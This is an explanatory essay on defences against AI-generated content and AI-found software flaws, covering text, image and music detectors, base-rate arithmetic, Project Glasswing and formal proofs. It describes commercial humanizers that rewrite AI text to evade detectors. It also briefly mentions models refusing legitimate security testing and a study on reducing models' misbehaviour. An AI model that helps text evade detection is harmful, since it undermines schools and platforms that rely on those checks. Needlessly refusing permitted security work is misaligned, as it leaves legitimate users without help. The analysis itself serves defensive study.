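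Indicator found that Instagram's failures to label images weren't random. Instagram apparently couldn't read some companies' marks at all. Unless that has changed or Meta has another way to recognise those companies' output, a creator who uses only one of their generators could post any number of unlabelled pictures without a penalty. If the failures were random, even a weak detector might deter frequent offenders. Instagram labelled one image in seven in March, and if it caught unlabelled pictures at that rate, with the same independent chance for each, someone who posted ten would have a 79% chance of being caught at least once.

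## Defences that one organisation can deploy alone, 2023 to 2026

Meta can penalise people for posting unlabelled AI pictures only if it can recognise those pictures without the posters' help. A *post-hoc detector* tries to do this by analysing the picture, song or text itself, without relying on a mark. One organisation can use a detector without anyone else's cooperation, so if the claim is right, detectors should be succeeding where marks have struggled.

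In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. It didn't need any other company's cooperation, but OpenAI withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

### How a detector works

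To build the classifier, OpenAI collected pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, and trained a language model to tell them apart. The AI texts came from many models, including those of other organisations, which didn't have to mark their output or share a key. A detector like this scores each new text, and its operator chooses the threshold above which to flag it.

Watermark detectors test for a signal that the developer added, so the developer can calculate the false-positive rate in advance. A post-hoc detector relies on whatever differences exist between human and AI output, and people can estimate its error rates only by testing it on texts of known origin. Those rates can change when a new model comes out or when the writers are unlike those in the training data. Some texts also contain nothing to detect, such as OpenAI's example of a list of the first 1,000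 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

### Better detectors, and ways round them

Commercial text detectors are now far more accurate than OpenAI's was. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI search engines, tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and 200 from recent AI models, and reports that neither made a mistake. The sample is small, though, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 200 right.

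*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a much larger test, on 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treated as free of AI text. Pangram's latest version flagged two pages. An open model flagged 1,593, or about 8%, so one detector's result is a poor guide to another's. Detection rates also vary by language. On AI-written texts in languages other than English, Pangram caught 71% and the open model 36%.

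Detectors have more trouble with text that is partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors very rarely labelled one "AI", but when "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human.

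*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI detection works when people edit with AI or try to hide that they used it. The researchers took 642 summaries of academic papers, had Google's Gemini reword them or write new ones, then put the output through a *humanizer*, a commercial program that rewrites text to avoid detection.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
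|---|---|---|
| Original summaries from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original summaries from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Summaries that Gemini had reworded | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Summaries that Gemini wrote from the paper | 97% | 84–85% |
| All Gemini's versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

The second row is hard to interpret because some of those researchers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology summaries and 2% of the chemistry ones. Either theologians use AI far more, or their style looks more like a model's. Karr and colleagues found that text with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher.

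The last three rows are worse for schools. A student who asks an AI to polish an essay is more likely to be caught than one who has it write the whole essay and then uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to do more than correct grammar, so the figures probably overstate the risk to someone who wants only that. They also didn't check whether the humanized summaries still described the papers correctly. Even so, the humanizer clearly circumvented a measure that needs no coordination, so advances in capability can defeat detectors as well as watermarks.

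AI detectors have performed less well on images and verse than on ordinary prose. In January 2025 Indicator ran the headline "Deepfake image detectors flop basic test", and in June 2026 it warned that Pangram often misclassified AI-written verse.

### What a flag is worth

The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI content is. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, the detector flags 800 of those and 90 of the other 9,000, so a flag is right about 90% of the time. If AI wrote only 100, the same detector flags 80 of those and 99 of the other 9,900, so a flag is right about 45% of the time and more than half of the accused students are innocent.

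In general, if *p* is the share of items that AI made, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

d·p ÷ (d·p + f·(1 − p))

| Detector | Flags that are right if 10% of items are AI-made | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% (OpenAI's in 2023) | 24% | 3% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 90% | 45% |
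| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

When AI content is rare, cutting false positives helps far more than catching more AI text. If the detector in the second row caught every AI-written essay, the 45% would rise only to 50%. The third row uses the false-positive rate Pangram achieved on the control web pages. If that rate holds for students' essays, the base-rate problem mostly disappears, but a school that also acts on "mixed" labels can't assume that the rate holds.

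### Deezer and AI music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used a detector to find AI-made music among new uploads since the start of 2025. In June 2026 Deezer (2026) said it was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-made tracks a day, more than 44% of all new music. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations.

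The detector misses two in every thousand AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 genuine recordings, according to Schmahl, who writes for the music site Gearnews. About one flag in 10,000 would be wrong if half of all uploads were AI-made, rising to about one in 100 in a record collection where 1% of tracks were AI-made.

Detectors may work better on music than on text. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* explains that music generators leave inaudible traces in the songs they produce. Scientists at the University of Chicago built a browser extension that looks for the traces left by Suno and Udio, two popular generators. They are still working to keep up with newer generators, and Deezer presumably has to do the same. Deezer counts only fully AI-made tracks, which leaves out the mixed cases that cause so much trouble with text.

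Deezer also has a private reason to find these tracks. They accounted for only 1–3% of listening, but up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, including plays by bots. Royalties for fake plays reduce what real musicians are paid.

Deezer can label songs from Suno and Udio without those companies marking them, which is good evidence that one capable organisation can succeed alone. The case would show substitution only if generators or musicians had given up an established marking scheme because detectors worked so well. Deezer's labels don't help people listening on Spotify. Deezer has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026, but each streaming service has to decide whether to use it. Deezer's free checking tool lets listeners scan their own playlists even if their streaming service doesn't use the detector, though only people who already wonder about a song are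 likely to try it.

### Flaws that AI finds and people have to fix

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations instead of the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The organisations used it to search their own programs, in an effort called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

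Mozilla writes Firefox and can send the repaired version to its users. Anthropic had no such control over the more than 1,000 open-source projects that it searched itself. Anyone may use and change open-source code, and volunteers often look after it. Anthropic's public record shows how far the findings had got by 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
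| Anthropic or an outside security firm reported it | 5,087 |
| The project's maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers are known to have released a fix | 629 |

Outside firms had examined 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them, so most of the drop between the first row and the last isn't due to mistakes by the models. Anthropic attributes the first drop to the time people need to check each finding. Maintainers then need time too, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic now tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

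Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to judge the rest. In November, still only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. That may be an undercount, because maintainers don't always announce fixes. More than 3,000 of the reports also went out without an outside check, so some may be wrong. Delays in reporting are a problem too. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic told them.

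Companies using an ordinary public model on their own code did much better. They fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks this was largely because they were repairing their own software and didn't have to rely on volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that control over the code mattered more than the most capable model.

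A released fix protects only people who install it. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library (code that other programs reuse). It would have let an attacker forge a certificate and imitate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but billions of devices use wolfSSL. Each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own product, and some owners then have to update the device. Protection therefore depends on many companies, even though the capability to find the flaw came from one.

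#### Proofs that a program can't crash

A *formal proof* can show that software has no flaws of a precisely stated kind, which searching for flaws can never do. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

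Programmers had already written *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, for these libraries. Testing every input is impossible because there are more possible inputs just 40 characters long than atoms in the observable universe. Claude instead wrote proofs that the program would finish without a crash or a memory error on any input up to 64 megabytes. A separate program called Rocq checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

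The proofs cover 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They apply to programs compiled for a mathematical model of RISC-V, a type of chip that few phones or personal computers use. They don't rule out other kinds of bug. If a library's maintainers change the tested code, the new version needs its own proof.

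Claude had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove them safe, and those repairs help users only if the verified code replaces the old code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers to verified software: missing tools, high cost, and the risk that nobody adopts the result. AI has made the cost much lower, but organisations must still choose to replace programs that already seem to work.

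#### Who gets the strongest model

In June, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It mostly chose organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best defensive tools. A small hospital without access has to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws.

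A government can also interrupt access, so a company that creates a defence alone can't guarantee that its partners will keep it. In June 2026 a US export order shut down several versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. The government restored trusted defenders' access to the newer Mythos 5 first, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had lifted the remaining controls by 1 July without explaining them.

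### Safer models and the alignment tax

AI developers also try to make their own models safer, which each can do without waiting for anyone else. The *alignment tax* is whatever a developer gives up as a result, such as money, time, or some of the model's usefulness. For example, a model that refuses to help break into computers may also refuse a security engineer who is testing an employer's network. Anthropic runs a scheme that switches off some safeguards for professionals it has verified, which lowers the tax for them but adds the work of checking who they are.

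If a safer method has no drawbacks, or makes the model better, every developer has a reason to use it. Some methods may come close to having no drawbacks. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Anthropic published the method, so competitors can copy it.

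When one developer discovers a safety method, the others still have to choose to adopt it. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and one discovers a training method that cuts its chance to 1%. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident among the five falls from 41% to 35%. If all five use the method, it falls to 5%. Discovering the method is a best-shot good, because one success is enough, but 30 of the 36 percentage points of risk reduction come from the other four adopting it.

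If the method also makes a model slightly slower or less helpful, each of those four has a familiar reason to hold back from using it, because most of the people an accident would hurt are not its customers. Advances in capability reduce the burden of using the method if they make it cheaper, but they also make any delay more expensive.

A repaired browser resists attack whichever company's AI the attacker uses, whereas making Claude safer does not restrain a careless developer's model. Some defences can therefore limit the harm from developers who never cooperate, provided the people running the software install them.

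### Attackers get the technology too

A model that can find a software flaw for a maintainer can also find it for an attacker, and may write the program that exploits it. Humanizers that defeat text detectors are another example of this problem. OpenAI said in 2023 that it didn't know whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run. If each advance helps attackers and defenders equally, defences that depend on capability might improve every year without making anyone safer.

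Anthropic replies that defenders can get the technology first. In June 2026, it expected that many rivals would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Until then, Glasswing's partners could repair the most important software.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws. Even if they released all 629 known open-source fixes in the seven months after April, they would need about another four years at that pace to fix the rest of the reported flaws. The pace may rise sharply as AI writes more of the fixes, and many of the flaws are minor. But at the shorter end of Anthropic's forecast, rivals would have similar models as early as December 2026. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, about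 seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. This is awkward for defenders, who mainly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them.

Formal proofs strengthen the reply because they can permanently rule out a type of flaw. A better humanizer can defeat today's detector, and a better hacking model can find flaws that today's search missed. But no future model can find an input that crashes a program if a correct proof shows that none exists, as long as the real chip and operating system behave as the proof assumes. An attacker would then have to look for another kind of flaw, or for someone still running the old version.
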